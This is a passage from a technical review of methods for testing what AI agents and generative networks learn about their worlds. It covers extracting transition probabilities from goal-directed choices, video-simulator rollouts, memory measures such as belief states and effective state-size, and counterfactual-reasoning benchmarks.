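The bound is zero when P is 0 or 1. In the original corridor, with the gate made visible, one attempt at each transition would therefore be enough to recover the whole table from any agent with d below 1. Rare transitions are harder to recover. If P = 0.01, the bound at the same depth and failure rate as before is 0.021, about twice the probability, so the agent may have learned nothing about that transition.

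The theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that do, and to worlds that the agent sees only in part. For random choices, d must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two first actions would succeed half the time whatever P was. It would therefore meet a failure rate of 0.5 without providing any information about P. The guarantee is also weaker. With P = 0.5, d = 0.1 and a depth of 51, the error could be as high as 0.19.

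### Agents that look only one step ahead

The method can't recover anything from an agent that pursues only immediate results. Richens and colleagues call a goal myopic if the agent must achieve it directly after its first action. They prove that an agent can be perfect at all such goals without having learned the transition probabilities, and that no procedure can determine those probabilities, even partially, from its policy. Suppose the walker is in cell 0 and wants the gate open after its next action. Pressing the lever is the right choice whether it works 70% of the time or 20%, so the choice doesn't reveal the success rate. Either-or goals avoid this problem because the agent has to compare the lever's success rate with a series of thresholds.

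Goal depth counts sub-goals, not the number of steps over which an agent tracks effects. "Eventually reach cell 3" is a single sub-goal, but it takes four actions from cell 0 with the gate closed. The method also recovers only one-step probabilities. Long goals make these estimates more precise, but testing how well they predict distant effects requires chaining them together.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to only a few states. They trained agents on records of random behaviour. Agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals while keeping their average failure rate at 4%. As the goal depth n increased, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem.

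This supports the method more strongly than the theorem alone does. Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth tested, so d was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still worked when the average failure rate was low, at least in this small world. Scaling it up could be laborious. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 25 attempts, each combination needs up to 26 questions, for a total of up to 52,000. Few existing agents could take these questions as input, though some researchers have built agents that accept goals in the same formal language.

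### Certifying one transition at a time

An agent that is reliable in one part of its world may be very unreliable in another. Lu and colleagues prove that if a suboptimal agent's choices depend only on its goal and the current state, then for any fixed failure rate below 1, there is some sufficiently deep goal on which the agent fails more often than that. They therefore look for individual transitions on which the agent does well.

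They also ask a sharper question. Their agent chooses between getting exactly r successes in a fixed number of attempts and getting exactly r + 1. With N attempts, r is the likelier result when P is below (r + 1)/(N + 1), so each choice places P on one side of a known line. For the lever with P = 0.7 and ten attempts, a perfect agent's choices place P between 7/11 and 8/11. The estimate is the midpoint, about 0.68. The error is at most

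1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2d)) + dP(1 − P) / (1 − 2d)

provided that d is below 0.5. For P = 0.5, d = 0.1 and n = 51, this gives about 0.043, compared with 0.105 from the earlier formula. But the comparison isn't fair, because n means different things in the two formulas. Although Lu and colleagues call n the goal depth, in their proof it counts attempts, and n attempts need a depth of 2n + 1. The table compares the two bounds at equal depths, again with P = 0.5 and d = 0.1.

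| Attempts | Goal depth | Bound of Richens and colleagues | Bound of Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 51 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| 51 | 103 | 0.074 | 0.043 |
| 500 | 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.032 |

The newer bound is tighter at moderate depths, but it can never fall below 0.031 in this example. With many attempts, neighbouring numbers of successes become almost equally likely. An agent with a 10% failure rate may then choose either, and more attempts don't change this. Beyond a depth of about 490, the older bound is tighter.

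The newer bound covers only certified transitions, and the certification algorithm, as printed, takes the true value of P as an input. It certifies a transition if P lies within the range that the agent's choices imply. Lu and colleagues suggest that P could come from a simulator or recorded data, and point out that the estimate itself does not use P. Someone comparing a network with a reference world will know P anyway. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, certified transitions had much lower errors than uncertified ones, but this is partly because certification requires the true value and the estimate to fall within the same range. A report should therefore give the share of transitions certified as well as the error on those transitions.

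A second experiment is more informative because it tests whether certification predicts success on a longer task. In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent usually fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When asked to fetch the pen and write on the paper, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. This is only a case study, but it suggests that a few well-understood transitions can support a long plan that passes through them.

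An uncertified transition doesn't show that the agent has a false belief about it. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a wrong model of the world in which the same behaviour would be good. A walker that never presses the lever might have learned that the lever does nothing, but its behaviour is also consistent with knowing what the lever does and planning badly.

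### Encoded in the policy, but perhaps not used

A successful extraction shows that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the transitions. It doesn't show that the agent uses a model when it acts, and Richens and colleagues say so explicitly. In principle, an agent could store a separate response to every either-or goal, and the procedure would recover the same probabilities. Finding out whether a network uses an internal model requires intervening on its activations.

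The procedure also recovers the true dynamics of the world, which may differ from what the agent has learned. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that recovers the learned dynamics by assuming that the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, even if that model is wrong. A walker that had learned the lever works 40% of the time, when it really works 70%, would then switch at around four successes out of ten. The drawback is that this variant assumes the agent has a model in the first place.

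### New goals and changed worlds

An agent can predict the effects of all its actions without knowing which parts of the world affect which others. Suppose a lamp above the corridor's gate is lit whenever the gate is open, and a working press changes both in the same step. A table of transitions that includes the lamp is enough to plan for any goal, such as reaching cell 3 with the lamp lit. But the table would be the same whether the gate switches on the lamp as it opens or the lamp's light triggers the motor that opens the gate.

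If somebody removes the bulb, the lever still opens the gate under the first mechanism but not under the second. Richens and colleagues combine their result with Richens and Everitt's 2024 proof that adapting to enough such changes requires a causal model. They conclude that adapting to changed environments (*domain generalisation*) requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in the same environment (*task generalisation*).

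Either-or goals can therefore establish what an agent has learned about the effects of its own actions, but not everything about causes within the world. A transition table contains some causal knowledge, since it records what each action brings about, but Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much. To learn more, a tester has to change the environment itself and see whether the agent adapts. This is close to asking what would happen if a rule of the world were different.

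### Long rollouts of learned simulators

A learned simulator outputs its predictions directly, so the tester doesn't have to infer them from choices. In a *rollout*, the tester supplies a starting state and a series of actions, and the simulator predicts one step at a time, using each prediction as the starting point for the next. Restoring the true state after each step measures one-step accuracy. Letting the rollout run shows how errors build up, because each mistake becomes part of the input for the next prediction.

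In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in video models that simulate robots, to learn when such a model could replace a real robot in testing a policy. The policy chooses an action, the video model generates what the robot's cameras would see next, and the policy responds to the generated images. The table shows how closely several models matched real footage at the beginning and end of 40-second rollouts. PSNR measures pixel-by-pixel similarity in decibels (higher is better). FVD measures how much the generated videos as a group differ from real ones (lower is better).

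| Model | PSNR, 0–8 s | PSNR, 32–40 s | FVD, 0–8 s | FVD, 32–40 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | 14.05 | 6.88 | 174 | 444 |
| Wan 2.2 | 14.35 | 10.09 | 169 | 300 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 13.65 | 12.83 | 203 | 290 |
| LTX-Video | 13.38 | 12.74 | 217 | 261 |
| Wan 2.1 | 14.46 | 13.37 | 197 | 321 |
| Wan 2.1 with memory | 19.82 | 17.41 | 35 | 98 |

A model's performance in the first eight seconds is a poor predictor of its performance in the last eight. Among the five models without added memory, SVD falls from second best to worst by FVD, while LTX-Video rises from worst to best. SVD's PSNR drops by about 7 decibels, so its average squared pixel error grows about fivefold.

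Ma and colleagues conclude that long rollouts need persistent memory, but the evidence that memory improves the images is clearer than the evidence that it slows their decline. The model with memory was far better throughout, but much of its advantage was already present in the first eight seconds. After that, its PSNR fell by more than that of the same model without memory (2.4 decibels against 1.1), although its FVD rose by less.

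Neither measure shows whether the generated events follow from the robot's actions. To test this, Ma and colleagues compared the path of the robot's arm in the generated and real videos. With no information about the actions, a small version of Wan 2.1 scored 0.158 for trajectory accuracy. Adding the actions through cross-attention, a standard way to give a network extra input, raised the score only slightly, to 0.162. Drawing the actions as maps aligned with the image and combining these with the video data from the start raised it to 0.353. A version without the actions is a useful baseline for any simulator, because only accuracy above it is evidence that the simulator responds to the actions.

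### Which scores predict usefulness

Yang (2026) warns in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that measures of how good a video looks may not reflect how useful a model is for planning. Yang's gold standard is to train an agent inside the world model and then test it in the real world, though a bad result wouldn't show which part of the model was at fault.

Ma and colleagues checked a large set of automatic scores against human judgement. They drew on submissions from more than 100 teams in a public challenge and sampled 324,000 short rollout segments. Each complete episode was a chain of 20 to 30 segments, and three people rated it from 0 to 3. An episode got 2 or 3 if the simulated robot's success or failure matched the real robot's, and 0 or 1 otherwise. Raters gave the higher score in each pair to episodes with more faithful images and motion.

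| Automatic score | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Objects keep their appearance | 0.88 |
| Plausible three-dimensional space | 0.86 |
| The video follows the instruction | 0.84 |
| Its description matches that of the real video | 0.11 |
| Plausible physical contact, judged by an AI model | −0.11 |
| Stable pixels | −0.42 |
| Stable background | −0.45 |

The correlations for stable pixels and backgrounds are negative because a model can score very well on both by ignoring every action and generating a still image. Such a model has no causal reach, so choosing a simulator by these scores would tend to favour a worse one.

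The positive correlations need more caution. Ma and colleagues say in their summary that a simulator's usefulness depends more on long, action-faithful rollouts than on short-term visual realism, but as a group the measures of visual fidelity correlated best with the ratings (0.78). Part of the reason may be that good images raise the ratings themselves. Correlating each score with whether the outcome was right, regardless of image quality, would be more informative. The figure of 324,000 also makes the evidence look larger than it is. It counts segments, though one passage of the paper calls them annotated trajectories, and at 20 to 30 segments per episode they would make only 10,800 to 16,200 episodes. The correlations are calculated across submissions, which are far fewer.

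### Changing one cause at a time

A convincing video of a car braking hard doesn't show that the model has connected the strength of the braking with the result, because the model might generate almost the same video for gentle braking. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with pairs of videos. Both videos in a pair start from the same real image of a road or a robot arm, but their text prompts differ in one physical detail. For example, a van drives alongside a car, which accelerates in one prompt and brakes hard in the other. Neither prompt mentions which vehicle ends up ahead, so the model has to infer the result.

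The benchmark has 319 such pairs. They vary six things: surface friction, the material of an object or its surroundings, the placing of obstacles, where an action is applied, how strong it is, and the order of its parts. The scoring checks four things about each pair:

- each video shows the action in its prompt
- the motion is physically possible
- the rest of the scene stays the same
- the two outcomes differ as physics predicts

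The separate checks help locate a failure, since two identical videos fail for a different reason than two videos that differ only because the scenery has drifted.

None of the nine models scored above 52% on the paired measure, and the four open-source models scored around 28%. Most did much better when the judge looked at each video alone. Models scored 40.4% on pairs that varied the strength or extent of an action, but only 14.2% on pairs that varied friction. Cai and colleagues suggest that models do well when a change has easily visible effects, however hard the physics is. The scores fit this explanation, but six kinds of change are too few to separate how visible an effect is from how difficult it is to predict.

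Cai and colleagues used an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge the videos and checked its judgements against those of people. This check was necessary given what Ma and colleagues found when they used a different AI model to judge physical contact. *YoCausal* (2026) instead builds on experiments that treat surprise at an impossible event as a sign of understanding. It measures surprise using the likelihoods that video models assign to real footage.

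Paired videos could also test whether a model links an action to an effect that appears much later. For example, two 40-second robot rollouts could differ only in whether the gripper latches a drawer near the start, with the robot pulling the handle only at the end. If the model has enough reach, the drawer should stay shut in the video where it was latched and open in the other, even though the two videos look alike for most of the time in between.

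## Testing memory

A model that keeps the latched drawer shut at the end of a 40-second video must have remembered the latching for most of that time. A test of memory alone must separate how much information about the past is needed to predict the world, how much of it the network keeps, and how long the network keeps it. These quantities can differ widely. Repeating a ten-digit number immediately requires holding about 33 bits briefly, whereas tracking the corridor's gate requires holding at most one bit indefinitely.

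Recalling an item is also different from updating a state. If the walker presses the lever once and then wanders, a network can correctly predict the gate's state by recalling that press. If the walker presses it 37 times, recalling a single press isn't enough, so the network has to reverse a stored value at every press or go back and count the presses.

Memory can be in several places, and researchers may credit the wrong one if their test doesn't control for the others. In the table, "context window" means the recent input that a language model can process at once.

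| Place | What it could hold in the corridor | How to test without it |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | the gate's current position | replace them with activations from another run |
| Context window | the full list of past actions | hide the earlier part |
| Weights | the fact that the gate is usually closed | make open and closed gates equally common |
| External store | a written note, "gate open" | erase or falsify the note |

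A network's weights normally stay the same in every run, so they can't record what happened in a particular run. They can still produce good guesses if most test runs end with the gate closed.

### How much of the past matters

Physicists who study the limits of prediction group histories together if they give the same probabilities to every possible future. This is the probabilistic counterpart of the Myhill–Nerode groups used to count states. In 1989, James Crutchfield and Karl Young proposed measuring a process by the entropy of these groups, which they called its *statistical complexity*:

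C = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

where p(s) is how often the process is in group s. Suppose the corridor walker acts at random, and an observer knows where it started and sees every action. In the long run all seven states are equally common, so C = log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. The visible cell supplies 1.95 of these. The other 0.86 is exactly 6/7 of a bit: the gate's position is a fifty-fifty matter in cells 0, 1 and 2, where the walker spends six-sevenths of its time, and certain in cell 3. A network that reads the current cell therefore needs only 6/7 of a bit of memory on average.

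Often the observer can't be sure of the state. A *belief state* is the set of probabilities that an observer should give to each hidden state after everything seen so far. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the update after a new observation x as

η′ = ηTₓ / (ηTₓ1)

Here η is the row of current probabilities, and Tₓ contains the probability of each move between hidden states that also produces x. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

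Suppose the lever works only 90% of the time and the gate starts closed. If b is the probability that the gate is open, each press changes it to 0.9(1 − b) + 0.1b. Successive presses give 0.9, 0.18, 0.756 and so on, and after ten presses b is 0.446. By then the starting position has little effect on b, so an ideal observer could forget it with little loss. The world still has only seven states, but the observer can hold an unlimited number of different beliefs about them, so predicting a process can take more memory than generating it.

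A belief state also contains more than a prediction of the next symbol. Shai and colleagues give the example of a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random bit comes next, while one who sees "10" can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next. Both should give the next symbol a 50% chance of being 0, but only the observer who saw "01" knows that the symbol after that will be 0.

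The number of bits a task requires a network to remember does not measure how long it must remember them. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines the memory length of a world's transitions as the smallest number of recent observations and actions that predicts the next observation as well as the full history does. In the corridor, memory length is infinite because no fixed window is always long enough. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that memory length does not measure the number of bits, so a description of a memory task should give both memory length and bits.

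### What good performance forces an agent to remember

It has long been known that an agent can act optimally by tracking belief states. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a converse: an agent that does well on average must distinguish certain histories. The agent has to bet on whether a given series of actions will produce a given result. Its regret on a bet is

1 − (its probability of winning) / (the best possible probability)

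Take the histories "press" and "left" in the original corridor, both of which end in cell 0. The agent must bet on whether three steps right will lead to cell 3. If its memory is the same after both histories, it will bet the same way on both, and the right bets are opposite. Its average regret can't be lower than 0.5. In general,

average regret ≥ 2γq / (1 + 2γ)

where q is the share of test cases in which the agent's memory merges two histories that call for opposite bets, and γ is how far the true probabilities are from one half. With the unreliable lever, the gate is open with a probability of 0.9 after a press and 0 after a bump. Then γ is 0.4, and an agent that merges the two has a regret of at least 0.44.

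The bound also shows how an evaluation can miss a memory failure. If only 10% of the cases depend on the gate, an agent with no memory of it could average only 5% regret. Nayebi states that the theorem applies only to distinctions that the tests probe, so a tester should report regret on the memory-dependent cases separately.

A simple bet shows only whether the agent considers an outcome more or less likely than not. Nayebi constructs two worlds that have different probabilities but the same best bets. To recover the probabilities, the tester offers a choice between the bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varies that chance. With lotteries at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, a perfect agent prefers a bet on the gate being open after one press to nine of the ten lotteries, which gives an estimate of 0.9. With K lotteries and an average regret of δ, the mean squared error is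 at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most 0.15.

Extracting transition probabilities from an agent's choices, as described in the section on causal reach, doesn't provide similar evidence of memory when the agent can't see the whole state. Cifuentes proves that extraction still works even if every state looks the same, provided that the goals refer to the hidden states. After its first, informative choice, a successful agent can move at random until the required events have happened. It needs to have learned the transition probability, but it doesn't need to remember anything about the run and may get no sign that it has reached the goal. If the goals refer to observations and all observations are identical, an agent can be optimal without having learned anything about the world, so recovery fails. Cifuentes leaves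 open which transitions one could recover in less extreme cases.

Random movement can also replace memory in ordinary tasks. A corridor agent that responds only to the current cell, and always in the same way, can never get through a closed gate, because in cell 0 it either presses forever or never presses. If it chooses at random between pressing and stepping right, it will eventually reach cell 3. With a limit of four actions, the length of the shortest route, the memoryless agent succeeds at most 25% of the time, while an agent that remembers its press can always succeed.

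### Belief states in a network's activations

Shai and colleagues looked for belief states inside small transformers. They trained the networks on data from hidden Markov models, whose hidden states change with fixed probabilities and produce a symbol at each step. With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. For one process, Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal. A linear map from the network's 64 final-layer activations reproduced this fractal on held-out data. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the reproduced points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

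Because beliefs and next-symbol predictions are closely linked in Mess3, a second process provides better evidence of memory. It produces two random bits and then a third that shows whether they differed. It has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same next-symbol prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) far better than those between next-symbol predictions (0.31). The network had kept distinctions that would matter only later. The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers, so an ordinary layer-by-layer probe would have missed it.

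These processes had only three to five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks used the representations. A network also does not have to store beliefs linearly, since a hand-built transformer solves the second process perfectly without doing so. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier positions, alters the ideal belief updates. An imperfect match to the ideal beliefs may therefore reflect the architecture.

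Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues trained transformers on the joint output of two interacting agents in *Beliefs in feedback* (2026). The networks kept beliefs about the agents in separate parts of their activations, and linear probes recovered both with an R² of at least 0.992. When the researchers inserted a belief about one agent taken from a different history, the output moved about 98% of the way to the ideal prediction for that belief, although they could not steer every process they tried. Storing the beliefs separately takes less space. If the agents have three hidden states each and one of them chooses between two actions, a joint belief needs up to 17 numbers, while separate beliefs need 7. The number of dimensions a memory occupies is therefore a poor measure of how much it contains.

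The largest test so far uses ordinary language models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models, with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of the hidden Markov models for the study, so the language models had to infer the rules from the sequence as well as track the hidden state. Predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. From that point, linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99.

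The models kept less history than a high R² suggests. Balcells and colleagues also used simplified sequences, in which each letter depended only on the one before it or on no earlier letter, and probes recovered much of the same structure from most of these. The difference in R² between the full and simplified sequences is better evidence of memory. It was present for most processes and tended to be larger where theory predicted a larger one. The predictions of Qwen3.5-9B, one of the larger models, were typically about as accurate as those of an ideal predictor that sees only the last three to five letters. The activations usually contained enough information for better predictions, so the models kept more of the past than they used to make predictions.

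*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a triangle in the activations may not encode a mixture of hidden states. Several features can also form a triangle when each covers a different part of one underlying variable, in which case the best single feature predicts as well as the whole triangle. In natural language, it is also hard to know what to compare the shapes with. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) maps how language models represent probability distributions, but only for numerical tasks, because suitable continuous variables are harder to find in ordinary text.

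### Capacity and use

Finding one belief state doesn't show how much memory a network uses in total. Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, measure this for layers that one can write as y = Tu, where u is the sequence of inputs, y is the sequence of outputs and T is a matrix, which may itself depend on the input. Attention and many of its alternatives have this form. Let Hᵢ be the block of T through which inputs before step i affect outputs from step i onwards. Then

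effective state-size at step i = rank(Hᵢ)

The rank is the number of independent quantities that pass from the past to the future. A layer that outputs the running total of its inputs has a state-size of 1, however long the sequence, because it passes only the total forward. If a layer instead outputs each input three steps late, its state-size is 3, because it must store three inputs at once. Small numerical errors make nearly every measured rank too high. To correct for this, researchers can ignore singular values below a cut-off or use the entropy formula for effective rank from the section on structural depth.

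Capacity is the largest state that the layer's design allows. It is fixed for some recurrent layers but grows with the length of the input for standard attention. Parnichkun and colleagues trained four types of network to recall the values paired with given keys. Accuracy correlated much more strongly with state-size per key–value pair than with capacity per pair. They also found two kinds of failure. In *state saturation*, the network uses nearly all of its capacity and needs more, as happened with a capacity of 8 when there were many pairs. In *state collapse*, the network has enough capacity but doesn't learn to use it, so adding more wouldn't help. This happened in two of the designs with 128 pairs.

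On ordinary text, a network also needs to discard information that no longer matters. The state-size of several language models drops at tokens that separate one text from the next. Parnichkun and colleagues trained four models with a billion parameters each. The models whose state-size changed most at such tokens were best at recalling word pairs, although three of the four were about equally good at predicting text in general.

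Effective state-size measures how much a layer retains but not what it retains. A layer with a state-size of 50 could retain nothing about the gate, even though one number that changes sign at every working press would be enough to track it. If T depends on the input, the measure is also only a lower bound on the state that an equivalent step-by-step layer would need. It is most useful alongside a probe for the feature the task requires.

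### Varying the delay

Researchers can test how long a memory lasts by lengthening the gap between an event and its consequence while keeping everything else the same. Ni and colleagues did this with a T-shaped maze. The agent sees the location of the goal at the start, walks down a long corridor, and must turn the correct way at the end. It is penalised immediately for every wasted step, so the walk is easy to learn. Transformer-based agents solved the maze with gaps of up to 1,500 steps, while agents based on LSTMs, an older design that carries a fixed-size summary forward, began to fail at 250.

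In a second version, the agent had to take one step away from the corridor to see the goal's location. Both types of agent then failed at 250 steps. The difficulty was *credit assignment*, which is learning which earlier action led to a later reward, because the benefit of that first step appears only at the end of the maze. The transformer's memory can't have been the reason, as it had coped with a gap six times as long. Ni and colleagues measure the length of credit assignment as the number of steps before the best action starts to earn more reward than the alternatives, and they found that many supposed memory tests also require long credit assignment. An agent that fails such a test may have an adequate memory but have learned the wrong behaviour.

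Total reward can also hide a memory failure. In another of their tasks, an agent sees a colour, collects apples for a while, and then must choose the door of that colour. When the apple phase was long, the transformer agents earned much more reward than the LSTM agents, but mostly from apples. They chose the right door about a third of the time, close to the best an agent without memory could do.

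In the corridor, three kinds of run with 100 actions each would separate delay from updating:

| Run before the walk to the gate | What it tests |
|---|---|
| one press, then 99 idle actions | recall over a long delay |
| 99 idle actions, then one press | whether long runs cause errors by themselves |
| many presses, with idle actions between them | repeated updating |

An idle action could be a step left into the wall. Half of the runs of each kind should end with the gate open. For the single-press runs, this means starting half of them with the gate open and showing the network the gate's position.

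The last kind of run can continue until the network fails. If each update goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the gate is right after n presses with probability

½[1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ]

With e = 1%, accuracy is 91% after ten presses and 57% after a hundred, so a network that is accurate on short runs can be close to guessing on long ones. Asking for the number of presses instead of the gate's position makes the test harder, because the network needs log₂(N + 1) bits to count up to N presses but only one bit to track the gate. A language model should not be allowed to write down a running total unless the test is meant to include external memory.

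### Returning to a place

For models that generate video, the natural test is to turn the camera away from a scene and back again. The returning view will differ from the original even in a good model, because image quality drifts over time. One can correct for this by measuring three differences from the original view: after the camera has turned away and back (R), after the same time without turning (S), and in a fresh video generated from the same description (F). Then

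retention = (F − R) / (F − S)

is 1 if turning away did no extra damage and 0 if the model might as well have invented the scene again. If R is 20, S is 10 and F is 50, retention is 0.75. The tester also has to check that the camera really turned, since a still image would get a perfect score.

This measures only static memory. A test of updating needs something to change while it is out of view, such as the water level in a bath with the tap running. A model that reproduces the first image exactly when the view returns to the bath has failed, because the water should have risen. HY-WorldPlay fell behind on this kind of dynamic memory in *WorldMemBench*.

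### Rereading the past

A transformer can pass many of these tests without maintaining a state. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) explains that attention can retrieve, many layers later, information that the network stored at an earlier position. A network asked about the gate could therefore compute the answer from the presses in its context only when asked. Ni and colleagues gave their agents the entire episode as context, so the 1,500-step result shows that a transformer can find an old observation, but not that it carried the goal's location forward at each step.

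Nayebi's theorem also doesn't distinguish a network that stores a belief from one that recomputes it from the transcript. Its definition of memory includes any function of the history that the agent's bets depend on, including the complete transcript. Even a successful probe doesn't distinguish the two, because the network may recompute the belief at each position.

Blocking attention is one way to separate them. After the walker's last press, the experimenter lets the run continue for 20 idle actions, then prevents the network from attending to anything before those actions when it predicts the result at the gate. If the prediction is still right, the activations at the recent positions contained the gate's position. The block has to apply only from the end of the run, since applying it earlier would stop the network from forming a summary. A control should block an equally long stretch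 that contains no presses, to check that the block itself doesn't disrupt the network.

Another way to test memory is to insert activations that conflict with the text. Balcells and colleagues replaced the activations at the last ten positions with ones that represented a belief from a different history. When they did this in the final third of the layers, the output matched the inserted belief and not the letters in the context. When they instead steered activations in early layers over the last 5,000 positions, later layers often erased the inserted prediction and restored the original one. The later layers may have reread the letters, which were still available. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Balcells and colleagues also leave open whether the part of a belief that doesn't affect the next symbol influences any later prediction. One could test this by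 changing only that part, letting the sequence continue, and checking whether later predictions change when they should.

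## Testing counterfactual flexibility

A model that remembers the past can use it to work out the present state, but to answer a counterfactual question it must also infer a hidden fact from a run that happened and apply it to one that didn't. Counterfactual flexibility also includes working out what follows when a rule of the world changes. Many tests described as counterfactual measure only this second ability, so a report should give separate scores for the two.

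### Infer, change, predict

In a *structural causal model*, each variable is a function of its direct causes and of background facts whose causes are outside the model. Suppose the walker in the corridor starts in cell 0 and the gate is equally likely to be open or closed. The walker either presses the lever or bumps into the left-hand wall, and then tries to go right three times. Let g be 1 if the gate was open at the start and 0 if not, and let x be 1 if the walker pressed the lever and 0 if not. The walker ends in cell 3 if exactly one of g and x is 1, and in cell 2 otherwise.

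Say the walker pressed and reached cell 3. Where would it have ended without the press? Answering takes three steps:

1. *Abduction* infers the hidden facts from what happened. Since x was 1 and the walker reached cell 3, g must have been 0, so the gate had been closed.
2. *Intervention* changes one thing and keeps the rest. Here x becomes 0 and g stays at 0.
3. *Prediction* works out the result. Neither g nor x is 1, so the walker would certainly have stopped in cell 2.

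A model that skips abduction still gives the gate even odds, so it assigns equal probability to cells 2 and 3. That is wrong for this walker, although it would be correct for a new one.

If the evidence e doesn't settle the background facts u, abduction gives probabilities instead:

P(y would have followed from x′ | e) = Σᵤ P(u | e) P(y | x′, u)

For example, suppose the lever works only 90% of the time. The walker could have reached cell 3 because the gate was closed and the press worked (0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45) or because the gate was open and the press failed (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). The probability that the gate was closed is therefore 0.45/0.50 = 90%, which is also the probability that the walker would have stopped in cell 2 without pressing.

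*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) gives a check that any method of answering counterfactual questions should pass. The answers for individual cases, averaged together, must match the effect of the intervention on the whole population. With a reliable lever, half of the walkers who press reach cell 3 and would have stopped in cell 2 without pressing, while the other half reach cell 2 and would have stopped in cell 3. The correct counterfactual answers therefore average to fifty-fifty, which matches the population effect. A model that always answered "cell 2" would fail this check, but a model that skips abduction would pass because it gives fifty-fifty for every walker. A tester therefore also has to score the individual answers.

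### Programs with a hidden number

In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests of language models leave out abduction. If a question states every relevant fact, the model can answer it by changing the input and calculating forwards, which is reasoning about an intervention. They therefore write short programs that contain a hidden number.

One of their programs picks a whole number r from 2 to 8. If the input x is above 15, it returns x + r when r is below 5 and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. Suppose the input was 10 and the program returned −6. What would it have returned for an input of 20 with the same r? Since r − 10 = −6, r was 4, so the answer is 20 + 4 = 24. In the interventional version of the question, the tester reveals r and leaves the program unchanged.

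State-of-the-art models of the time, such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, were 25–40% less accurate on the counterfactual versions than on the interventional ones. Vashishtha and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the models consistently failed at the abduction step. The gap may overstate the weakness, because working backwards to r also takes extra calculation. Asking for r alone would show how much of the gap comes from that calculation and how much from failing to see that r matters.

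Some observations fit several values of r. If the program above returned only the remainder after division by 3, an input of 10 and an output of 0 would fit both r = 4 and r = 7. An input of 20 would then have given 0 or 2, depending on r. Vashishtha and colleagues score a model against the full set of valid answers, using both exact match and an F1 score, which gives partial credit. A model that answered only "0" would get an F1 of 0.67.

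They also checked whether models trained on these questions learn the three steps or just what the questions look like. They trained small Qwen models on programs with if–else conditions, then tested them on programs with loops or several hidden numbers and on word problems with a hidden cost, such as the service fee for an office party. Training the models to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions raised accuracy by about 40% on familiar programs, but not on new program structures or word problems. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers improved accuracy on those as well. When a model is known to have trained on counterfactual questions, testers should therefore change the structure of the questions as well as the numbers.

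### When the right answer is a range

The tester could reveal the hidden number r. But for some counterfactuals, nobody can supply the missing fact, because it concerns two actions that can't both happen. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) explains that the outcome of the action not taken is by definition unobserved.

Suppose the corridor's lever works 50% of the time when the walker presses gently and 70% of the time when it presses firmly. The walker presses firmly and the gate opens. Would a gentle press have failed? Experiments can measure the two success rates to any precision, but the walker can't press both ways on the same occasion. The table shows three ways 100 occasions could divide up, all with the same success rates.

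| | Firm works whenever gentle does | Unrelated | As opposed as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both would work | 50 | 35 | 20 |
| Only firm would work | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Only gentle would work | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Neither would work | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Chance that gentle would have failed, given that firm worked | 29% | 50% | 71% |

If a and b are the success rates of gentle and firm presses, and c is the share of occasions on which both would work, then

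max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ c ≤ min(a, b)

and the chance that a gentle press would have failed is (b − c)/b. The data allow every value from 29% to 71%, and repeating the experiment will never narrow this range. Such a counterfactual is *unidentified*. An assumption can narrow it, though. If the lever's mechanism guarantees that a firm press works whenever a gentle one would, the answer is 29%.

*WorldKernel* (Rovai, 2026) uses the same two rates for a treatment and its outcome. Rovai gave the full experimental results to a language model, identified only as "Claude", and asked five times for the probability that the treatment had been necessary. It answered 0.40 every time. The preprint describes this as the estimate for unrelated outcomes, but by its own calculation that estimate is 0.50. The data allow an answer of 0.40 but don't favour it over any other value in the range.

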